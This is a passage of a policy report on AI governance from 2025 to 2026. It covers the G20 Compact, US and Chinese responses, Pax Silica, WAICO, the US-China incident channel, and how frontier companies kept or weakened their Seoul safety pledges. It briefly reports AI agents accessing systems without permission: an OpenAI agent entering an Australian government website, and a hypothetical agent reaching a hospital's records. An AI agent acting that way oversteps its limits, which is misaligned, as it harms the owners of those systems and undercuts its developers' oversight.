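About half of the world's states therefore have no seat, even indirectly. Norway, Barbados, Singapore and Switzerland are among them, although each has led or will lead talks on AI. Britain can invite some as guests, but they have no right to attend. The Compact's supporters can fairly answer that most of these states don't build frontier models, but some will still have to decide whether to apply standards they did not help write.

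| Who decides? | G7 | G20 |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | Members attend by custom; the chair picks extra guests | The same, although Trump said he would leave out South Africa in 2026 |
| Agenda | The chair, for one year | The chair; Britain for 2027 |
| Text | The chair leads the drafting; members agree by consensus | The same, although leaders adopted the 2025 text without the United States |
| Money and staff | The chair; the OECD runs the Hiroshima reporting | The chair; AISI drafts the standards |
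| Follow-up | Each government at home, and the next chair if it chooses | The same |
| Next host | A fixed rotation | Members agree it in advance |

South Korea is due to take the G20 chair in 2028. It widened the agenda of the second AI summit when it helped Britain run it, so it may continue the Compact but change its emphasis. Britain could reduce the risk by asking the OECD to collect reports on the standards, as the G7 did with the Hiroshima code. Otherwise AISI, which answers to the British government, would probably have to keep the standards up to date.

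## How the United States and China respond

Burnham can't get his Compact through the G20 without the United States and China. Other convenors have a milder form of the same problem because the two countries hold most of the computing power. Both governments know that hosts want them to take part.

A powerful state in that position can join the talks and bargain over the text. It can send junior officials to listen and put a position on record without committing a minister. It can abstain by staying away or by attending but not signing. It can raise the matter directly with its main rival, or found its own body and invite others to join.

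The political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane described a version of the last choice in *Contested Multilateralism* (2014). They used the term for cases in which states or other actors, unhappy with an international institution, move to another existing one or create a new one to challenge the first one's rules, practices or mission. For instance, Germany, Denmark and Spain thought the International Energy Agency gave too little priority to renewable power, so they led the founding of a separate agency for renewables in 2009.

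Since 2023 Washington and Beijing have tried each of the five choices, sometimes several in the same year.

| Choice | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Join | Signed at Bletchley Park (2023) and New Delhi (2026) | Signed at Bletchley Park, Paris (2025) and New Delhi |
| Send junior officials | UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Sent a vice-minister to Bletchley Park |
| Abstain | Refused the Paris summit statement; signed neither call of autumn 2026 | Did not endorse the Seoul ministers' text; signed neither call |
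| Deal with the rival | Dialogue and incident channel with China, September 2026 | The same |
| Found its own body | Pax Silica, December 2025 | WAICO, proposed in July 2025 |

### What Washington objects to

Vice-President Vance complained in Paris that regulation could kill the AI industry. Other members of the administration have also objected on grounds of sovereignty. Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

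The administration also worries about losing its lead. Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argues that the lead itself is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

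The sovereignty argument would be a strong reason to reject a body that could inspect American laboratories or order them to stop work, but no such body exists. The argument is a weaker reason to avoid talks that can't bind anyone. The argument about the American lead is harder to answer, because a government that believes it is ahead gains little from a limit its rival might ignore. It could gain from a limit the rival also accepts, which helps explain why an administration that dislikes global governance was willing to negotiate with Beijing.

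Washington accepts some kinds of government control over AI. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, which Tanner and colleagues describe. It set up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered", and a voluntary framework under which developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access before release. The order rules out compulsory licences. It gives the leading role to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, while the standards institute that houses the government's AI testing centre is only consulted. Security officials and the Treasury therefore handle most American oversight of frontier AI, and much of it is secret, which makes it hard for other governments to join.

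### A working-level official in Geneva

The United States attended the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue in July. Its speaker, Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, emphasised adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. The EU sent the head of the European Commission's technology department, who warned against a race to the bottom.

Sending an adviser has advantages for Washington. She can find out what other governments want and object to it on the record, and nobody can later claim that a member of the cabinet agreed to anything. Other delegations learn the American position but have nobody to bargain with. At a private discussion two weeks later, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants agreed that American engagement would make progress more likely in any multilateral forum. Few governments would dispute that, and it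 gives the United States a reason to keep its engagement scarce.

### Pax Silica

The State Department has put more effort into its own coalition, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. The coalition aims to secure supplies of semiconductors, rare earths and AI technology. Members that make chips or mine minerals agree to work with the others so that no hostile supplier can cut them off. The coalition's name doesn't mention China, which processes most of the world's rare earths.

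Ten partners joined Pax Silica at its second summit, held in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 24. The new members included the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and Kazakhstan. The United States and 34 other nations signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which committed them to a pro-growth approach to AI. More countries signed this statement than had endorsed the Nordic call by late October.

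The coalition has some money. On 1 July the State Department invited bids for three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each, using funds it had repurposed from the CHIPS Act, an American law to support semiconductor manufacturing. The agreements would pay for a digital system that certifies the origin of chips, AI equipment and minerals so that customs officers can clear them faster. Panama's ports would test it first.

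Some people at the July discussion asked what Pax Silica had to offer, since it had published no framework or roadmap. They also thought its funding was small for its ambitions, though they expected more money to follow. Both criticisms are fair, but the coalition was only seven months old.

This is what Oran Young calls structural leadership, which Britain lacked. The United States can offer partners access to chips, models and its own market, and can presumably withhold it. Pax Silica does not deal with dangerous capabilities or loss of control, so it is not strictly a rival to the AI summit series. But governments can use it to be on good terms with Washington over AI without discussing safety.

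### An accord with six companies

The White House has also dealt with AI companies directly. On 29 September Trump signed an accord on "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to deal with risk, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), which implies that no court can enforce it.

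An external auditor would be an advance if it saw enough and could publish what it found. Foreign governments would benefit too, since their citizens use the same models. But those governments had no part in writing the accord, and it gives them no right to see an audit. They will have to ask the company or the White House whether the company passed.

### What the hold on Fable 5 taught other governments

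Early in the summer, the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's newest models, including Fable 5. Cameron Kerry, one of Tanner's co-authors, called the restrictions an "embargo" in the title of a commentary on 1 July and thought they ruined the administration's hopes of exporting American AI. Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.1, on 1 September, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* (2026).

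Governments that rely on American systems learned that even if their hospitals and ministries have a contract with a company, another government can decide whether the company delivers. Tanner and colleagues report that many countries that had just signed up to Pax Silica were soon seeking reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models. Being allies of the United States evidently wasn't enough to reassure them. In the autumn, Britain, perhaps the closest American ally, found that its testers had to wait for American approval too.

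Security may well have justified a delay. A government that thinks a model can break into computers has good reason to check it before release, and the Nordic call asks for such checks. But Washington made the decision alone, which is a problem for everyone else. The administration objects to an international body having power over frontier models, yet it used that power itself, and its decision affected other countries.

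Some companies have reacted by switching to Chinese models where American ones are less accessible or affordable, or by using both. This reduces their dependence on one supplier but gives Beijing more influence. Chinese developers have also begun to hold back some models and release others in stages. A country that wants to be safe from both governments would need its own computing power and models, which very few can afford.

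### How China founded WAICO

China offers these countries a different bargain. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported that Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Officials said they wanted to align countries' development strategies, rules and technical standards, and gradually build a global framework that respected national differences. They suggested Shanghai for the headquarters, citing the city's strength in AI.

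President Xi Jinping took the proposal to the leaders' summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) that autumn. Fudan University notes that this was the first time China's top leader had formally made the proposal at such a gathering. The United States had skipped the leaders' meeting, so Xi could present China as the great power that still believed in multilateral cooperation, and no one of equal rank was there to dispute it.

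Representatives of 29 countries, including China, Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Guterres attended the ceremony. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, and counts ten African and 12 Asian founders. People at the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised saw "few African" participants. Both descriptions can be accurate, because ten is more than a third of the founders but less than a fifth of Africa's states.

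Two weeks later, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam also signed, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That brought the total to at least 34 signatories. Kazakhstan, which apparently saw no need to choose between the two, had joined Pax Silica only three weeks before it signed in Shanghai.

### What the founding agreement settles

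The fullest official account in English is China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), a summary of three paragraphs. It answers some of the questions that a prospective member would ask:

| Question | Answer in the official summary |
|---|---|
| What is it? | An independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter |
| Who belongs? | The 29 first signatories are founding members; no terms for later ones |
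| Where is it? | Shanghai |
| What is it for? | International cooperation and global governance on AI |
| Where does safety come in? | AI should develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" |
| How do members vote? | No rule given |
| Who pays? | No budget or scale of contributions given |
| Is it in force? | No date or required number of ratifications given |

That account mentions safety only as one of three adjectives. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from an association of communications authorities in former Soviet countries, lists wider access to AI before safe, ethical and trustworthy systems among the objectives. Neither account mentions dangerous capabilities, testing before release or incident reports. WAICO may take these up later, but its founders seem to have been more interested in getting AI than in restraining it. Many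 governments showed the same preference in New Delhi.

The signatures also don't prove that the organisation legally exists. China has ratified the agreement, but the title "founding member" has no legal standing until enough of the other signatories ratify it too.

### Whether WAICO belongs to its members

China's foreign ministry describes WAICO's approach as "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", and Chinese officials said in 2025 that they were ready to discuss the arrangements with any country willing to join. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, called WAICO's governance "structurally open" and praised it for imposing no ideological conditions on members, unlike some Western-led processes. CGTN also described tiered, phased membership and votes for companies, but it was writing a year before the agreement was signed, and the official summary of the agreement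 mentions neither.

China also argues that existing talks leave out most of the world. This criticism has merit, since a government that was not at the Bletchley summit, has no seat in the G20 and owns no frontier model may reasonably prefer a body that offers it membership by treaty.

The US State Department warned in 2025 that WAICO could export "techno-authoritarian governance", a phrase that the broadcaster CGTN quoted in order to reject it. The fear is that members will adopt Chinese surveillance and censorship practices along with Chinese technical standards. WAICO's published purposes don't show whether this will happen. Participants in the July discussion saw few high-level signatories and no clear commitments, and thought the launch was largely about optics. They believed China had done more for poorer countries by releasing models that anyone can download.

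A country doesn't own an organisation just because it hosts the headquarters. The United States hosts the UN but cannot dictate its agenda. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank is a closer comparison, because China proposed it, hosts it in Beijing and is its largest shareholder. China's published voting share is about a quarter, which is enough to block the most important decisions but not to make any decision alone. Members, including Britain, Germany and France, knew this when they joined.

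WAICO's members may have a similar protection, or a better one, but the six control questions can be only partly answered so far. China issued the invitations, proposed the organisation's purposes and obtained its headquarters. The official summary omits the rules that determine whether China's partners can change the agenda, appoint staff or refuse a budget. If each member has one vote and the organisation pays its own staff, WAICO would be closer to multilateral ownership than anything in the AI summit series. If China supplies the director and most of the money, the treaty will make less difference than it appears to.

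Morse and Keohane's idea fits this case only loosely. In their account, challengers take on an institution with established rules, but in July 2025 AI had hardly any such institution. The General Assembly didn't create its panel and dialogue until a month after Li's speech, and the summit series had no members. Beijing presents WAICO as a supporter of the UN, and Guterres's attendance helped it do so. If China is contesting anything, it is American allies' habit of meeting first and inviting others afterwards. Pax Silica fits the idea even less well, because supply chains had no comparable institution.

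### How the US–China talks began

While each power was building its own group, the two governments were also preparing to talk to each other. Trump and Xi agreed to the talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). They did so two months before the WAICO signing, which weakens Chinese commentators' later claim, reported by Asia Times (2026), that Washington wanted the talks because WAICO's launch had alarmed it.

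The American requests were narrow. Officials wanted cooperation in monitoring cyberattacks by AI systems, and suggested asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information that would help prevent such attacks. This would extend the idea behind the White House accord to China. The officials also planned to complain about distillation, the practice of training a cheaper model on the output of a better one. These details come from the Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, which draws on a Reuters report based on unnamed sources.

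Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, held the first talks on AI in the days before Xi's visit to Washington in late September. World Journal's *美中經貿磋商達多項共識 就AI首次對話* reported that the talks were part of their trade negotiations. This put AI on the agenda of negotiations that both countries' leaders cared about. It also made trade negotiators responsible for AI safety, and they may be tempted to bargain it against tariffs and soybeans.

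### What the two governments say they agreed

After the summit, the White House said the United States and China had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November, and had agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the passage.

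The Chinese account is no longer than the American one. Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* lists eight points of consensus. The AI dialogue is seventh, after cooperation against drug trafficking and before the loan of two giant pandas to a zoo in Atlanta. The two accounts agree closely on substance. Both mention risks and benefits, a next meeting in November and a channel for incidents.

The United States and China differ over what to call the technology. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", while Xinhua continued to use "artificial intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry said it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but it did not adopt that wording. The disagreement is minor, but governments that describe an agreement differently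 on the first day may well differ later about what it covers.

### How an incident line might work

Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Some people had compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which was really a pair of teleprinters. The 1963 agreement that created that link had an annex specifying the machines and the cable route.

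Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the channel could work, both governments would have to require their main AI companies to report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. He thought one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent accessing websites or other systems in either country without permission.

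Suppose a Californian company is testing an AI agent, and the agent gets into a Chengdu hospital's records. The company has to notice, which OpenAI did not do immediately in July. It then has to tell Washington, where an official decides whether the event is serious enough to pass on to Beijing. The message has to reach someone there who understands it and can find the hospital. By then, Chinese investigators may have traced the intrusion to an American company and concluded that it was an attack.

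The channel's main purpose is to prevent an accident from being mistaken for an attack. Melanie Sisson, of the Brookings Institution, separated accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The two can look identical to the victim. An early warning makes the innocent explanation more believable, but Beijing would want evidence. That evidence would be the company's records, which also show what its newest model can do. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how the two sides protect such information.

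American specialists had low expectations. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the two governments could achieve together. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, so neither side wants to slow down. McGuire still saw value in talking, because each government would learn how the other understood the risks.

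### From September to Shenzhen

On 10 November, the day after taking part in Macron's Paris meeting, Bessent described a larger agenda. He expected the United States and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command. He said the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. Exchanging test methods would be a substantial step, because China was not part of the joint testing discussions at Bletchley.

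Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved. According to VOA, no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement. Xinhua quoted Xi as telling Trump that their countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This statement is compatible with Bessent's account but much less specific.

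In November 2024, Xi and then-President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put this in writing. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more, if Bessent described it correctly, but the evidence for it is a television interview. A week later, neither government had explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments would have to decide what counts as a major operation, and whether a person who approves a machine's list of targets in ten seconds is "involved".

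In its account of Shenzhen, the Chinese government also promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for the wider relationship. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that Washington had published no account of its own by the following day. It remains unclear whether the incident line has any staff or an agreed threshold.

The two countries also continued to compete. Three days before their presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

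Analysts quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Xi had done better out of the year's summits. One of them, Kuo Yu-jen, said Xi's aim was to drag things out and keep talking. Xi had also hosted the first joint meeting of the Chinese, American and Russian leaders, which gave him the prestige that Sunak had wanted from Bletchley. On AI safety, it is hard to say that either Xi or Trump gained much, because neither has yet given anything up.

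### Whether the two powers should settle terms first

The argument for starting with a deal between the United States and China rests partly on their large share of computing power and partly on doubts about starting at the UN. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised doubted that the General Assembly would achieve anything substantial unless the two countries first cooperated on particular issues, such as responding to incidents with downloadable models.

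Li Yan directs technology and cybersecurity research at a Chinese state think tank. In *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, Li compares the AI race to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both do better by holding back but each fears that the other won't. Li argues that calls to slow down only make the competitors speed up, so both countries have to slow down together, and that as the two strongest AI powers they have a special responsibility to do so. An American sceptic could accept this argument and still ask how either country would know that the other had slowed down.

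There is a precedent in arms control. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union put identical drafts of a nuclear non-proliferation treaty before a committee of other states. Those states then won changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. Nearly every country eventually joined. But the treaty still allows five states to have nuclear weapons and bars the rest from having them, and India has refused to sign it for that reason.

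Other governments fear something similar with AI. The two powers could agree on limits that keep everyone else behind, or on incident rules that protect only themselves. They could also leave out access, which is what most countries ask for. Several people at the July discussion worried that Pax Silica and WAICO would together turn AI governance into a choice between two camps. The hold on Fable 5 had just shown what it is like to depend on terms that somebody else sets.

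These governments have less bargaining power than their predecessors had in 1967. The nuclear powers needed other countries to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty because its purpose was to have those countries forgo nuclear weapons. The United States and China need other countries' minerals, chip-making machines, ports and customers, but they don't need a country like Norway to promise not to build a frontier model. The State Department's work on Pax Silica suggests that it knows the United States has these needs. Kazakhstan, which both sides have courted, may be in a better bargaining position than many richer countries.

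The case for the United States and China going first is strongest where only they can act, such as in limiting their own armed forces or warning each other about an accident that looks like an attack. It is weaker for incident categories and testing methods. Singapore and its partners can work on incident categories, and testing institutes can compare their methods, without waiting for Washington and Beijing, which have put very little in writing so far. If other countries finish first, the two powers might adopt their definitions.

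They also have a practical reason not to leave the subject to the dialogue. In June, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website, but the United States and China describe the new line of communication as connecting only Washington and Beijing.

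## How AI companies respond

An Australian investigator who wants to know why an OpenAI agent got into a government website in June will probably have to ask OpenAI.

### What hosts and companies want from each other

Frontier AI companies hold the models, most of the test results and the records of what went wrong. A government that convenes talks can order a company to hand these over only if the company falls under its laws, and most host countries have no frontier developer. Voluntary agreements don't always secure access either. Four large developers agreed at Bletchley Park to open their systems for testing before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to give Britain's institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

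AI companies have their own reasons to attend safety summits. The first government to write a test for a risk, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons, will probably ask developers how they already test for it, and a developer that attends can recommend its own method. A shared test also saves work. If four countries each set a different test, a company has to run all four, and the same model may pass three and fail the fourth. Executives who pledge safety beside a prime minister also get credit immediately, long before anyone can check whether they followed through.

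### What sixteen companies promised at Seoul

The best test of such pledges is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made to Britain and South Korea in May 2024, because they had a deadline and outsiders have since checked them. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists nine American signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France and Zhipu from China.

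Each company promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the Paris summit of February 2025. In its framework, the company would:

- set thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable, and explain how it chose them;
- describe the safeguards that will keep risks below those thresholds;
- set out what it will do if a model crosses one, including not developing or deploying the model at all if no safeguard is good enough;
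- explain what part governments, academics and other outsiders play in checking all this.

The companies could change their approach if they gave their reasons in public. They also agreed to share details too sensitive to publish with "trusted actors", such as the government of the country where they have their headquarters. None of the 16 companies had its headquarters in Britain, so the British government, which had started the summit series, had no clear claim to those details. Tech Monitor reported that Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said that regulation would have to accompany them.

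### Who published a framework

At most ten of the original 16 companies met the deadline. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks by March 2025, but two of them, Magic and Nvidia, joined after Seoul, as did 01.AI and Minimax. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records new signatories as late as 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on its devices.

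The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, published a stricter review the week after the summit. It found that ten of the 16 companies had failed to meet every part of the promise. They included Meta and xAI, which had both published something. The highest grade was Anthropic's B-, and six companies received an F.

The companies that were late to publish frameworks did not catch up. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still counted twelve frameworks in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

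Mistral's absence is awkward because it is France's best-known AI developer and France hosted the summit that set the deadline. When another review gave Mistral a failing grade in July 2026, the company told Axios that customers can build their own safety controls into its downloadable models, and that open models are a check on a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). That worry about power is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why Mistral never published the framework it promised. Mistral arguably needs thresholds more than its competitors do, because it can't recall a downloadable model after release.

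### What reviewers found in the frameworks

Stelling and her colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Results ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, so most could improve a great deal without devising new measures. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them, although under the Seoul text it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

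The marks are low partly because SaferAI compared a very young practice with industries that have had decades to learn. SaferAI also graded written frameworks rather than conduct, so a company could do well while ignoring its own framework, and one with careful staff but a thin framework would do badly. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third.

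METR's comparison shows more directly whether the frameworks reflect the promise not to develop or deploy a model that is too dangerous. Nine of the twelve had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six had both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that by July 2026 four of those six companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. It did not cover the other two, G42 and Microsoft. The institute campaigns for strong action on catastrophic risk, and Axios pointed out that several of the index's seven reviewers share its concerns. But anyone can check this finding by comparing the companies' published policies. The Seoul text allowed companies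 to change their commitments if they explained the changes, but Stelling and colleagues had already found some commitments weakening without a clear justification.

Companies have a mixed record on other voluntary promises too. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on commitments they made to the Biden administration. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, all scored at least 66%, while the other ten averaged 40.7%. The Forum publishes guidance on meeting such commitments, which may help explain the gap. Its members are also among the largest developers, with more staff to do the work and more journalists watching them.

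Legislators have since given the frameworks some legal force. The EU's code of practice requires a framework from companies that use the code to show they comply with the AI Act. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, which also gives them some reason to keep it vague. The companies' promise at Seoul therefore led to something more durable than the summit, mainly because governments that could pass laws acted on it.

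### Anthropic's rewrite of its pause pledge

Anthropic's retreat drew the most attention because it had written one of the first policies of this kind and usually ranked first in the reviews. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had pledged since 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The new policy includes a safety roadmap, risk reports with provision for external review, and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic had revised it four more times by 8 July.

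Anthropic mainly argued that the danger depends on what all frontier developers do. If it stopped and its competitors carried on, one of them would still build the dangerous model, and might be less careful. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" when competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost quoted.

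The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw a broken commitment, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety promise was worth anything. That conclusion goes too far, since Anthropic still publishes more than most laboratories and gave its reasons, as the Seoul text required. But that text made no exception for a company whose competitors were continuing development, and everyone at Seoul knew that the companies were competing. A host that collects a pledge like this should assume that the company will keep it only while doing so puts the company at little disadvantage.

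The rewrite helps explain what the leading companies ask of governments. A company that fears others will overtake it during a pause can't solve that problem with its own pledge, but a rule that binds its competitors might solve it.

### The offer at Évian

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind brought a proposal to the G7 lunch in June. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the leaders not to cede their responsibilities to "AI labs like mine", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged them to "resist the temptation to splinter". Amodei proposed cooperation without China, including on access to frontier models and trade in chips, according to a source cited in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026).

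In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, recommended accepting the offer but said that governments and civil society should help write the standards and that the standards should be enforceable. Otherwise, he warned, the companies would get the appearance of accountability without the substance. He pointed to the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. Countries that ignore those standards risk being blacklisted in the financial markets.

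An AI body would lack a penalty as strong as blacklisting, which hurts because nearly every country's banks need to deal with foreign ones. An AI standard would need such a penalty, and the nearest candidate is Macron's reported idea of making market access depend on the Paris Call's principles.

Wheeler's examples of the behaviour he wants to regulate mostly concern competition, such as fair access to computing power for smaller developers. A standards body could achieve all of that without making any model safer. Brookings discloses that Google and Meta are among its donors, though his article does not favour them.

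### Calls to slow down

In September some of the same executives went further. On 9 September OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Three days later, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called on AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported this appeal, according to Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026). Amodei returned to the subject in another essay in November.

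Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, but neither company can coordinate the industry alone.

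A general slowdown might benefit these companies by preserving their lead over smaller competitors. Their lobbying has also been less consistent than their essays. The Future of Life Institute credited OpenAI with calling for global institutions that could slow development when needed, but advised both OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their public policy positions with their stated safety commitments.

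Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed the calls to slow down, according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies concerned, so a slowdown would probably reduce its sales. Zuckerberg argued that each laboratory already has the responsibility and incentive to train models at a safe pace, partly because it faces significant liability if they cause harm.

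Liability is a good incentive when a court can trace the damage to one company and the company can afford to pay, but it works poorly for a catastrophe, which could cost more than any company owns. The law is also too unsettled to support Zuckerberg's argument, since governments were still promising in the Paris Call to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm.

### Von der Leyen's invitation

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, took up Amodei's theme on 16 September. She told the European Parliament that she would invite the main frontier laboratories to discuss how the EU could "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". She also promised joint work with Canada, Britain and others on evaluation, verification, early warning and AI security, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026).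 It is unclear whether the laboratories have met her or whether anything has come of the invitation.

The European Commission's president spoke only of "support", although the Commission enforces binding rules on these companies. It could use the AI Act to demand information from them instead of inviting them to a discussion. Competitors that agree to slow down may be breaking competition law, which the Commission also enforces, so its officials could tell the companies what kind of agreement would be legal, which the companies can't settle for themselves.

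### Who signed in Paris

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere were among the companies that signed the Paris Call when Macron asked them to in November. Google and Meta had not signed it, though both had signed Trump's White House Accord six weeks earlier. The Paris Call remains open to new signatories, according to Libnanews.

| Company | Framework promised at Seoul | White House Accord, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
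|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Published | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Published | Signed | Not signed |
| Meta | Published | Signed | Not signed |
| Microsoft | Published | Not a signatory | Signed |
| Cohere | Published | Not a signatory | Signed |
| Mistral | Not published by July 2026 | Not a signatory | Signed |

Both texts are voluntary, so Google and Meta did not avoid any legal duties by staying out of the Paris Call. They may have objected to particular promises, such as creating ways to interrupt a model. They may also have cared more about pleasing Washington than Paris. Google later signed the ten principles that grew out of the King's meeting in Scotland, so it doesn't refuse every European text.

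Mistral's row shows why counting signatures can be misleading. In Paris, the company made new promises about disclosure even though, at the last check, it had not kept the one it made in Seoul.

### A commission of presidents and chief executives

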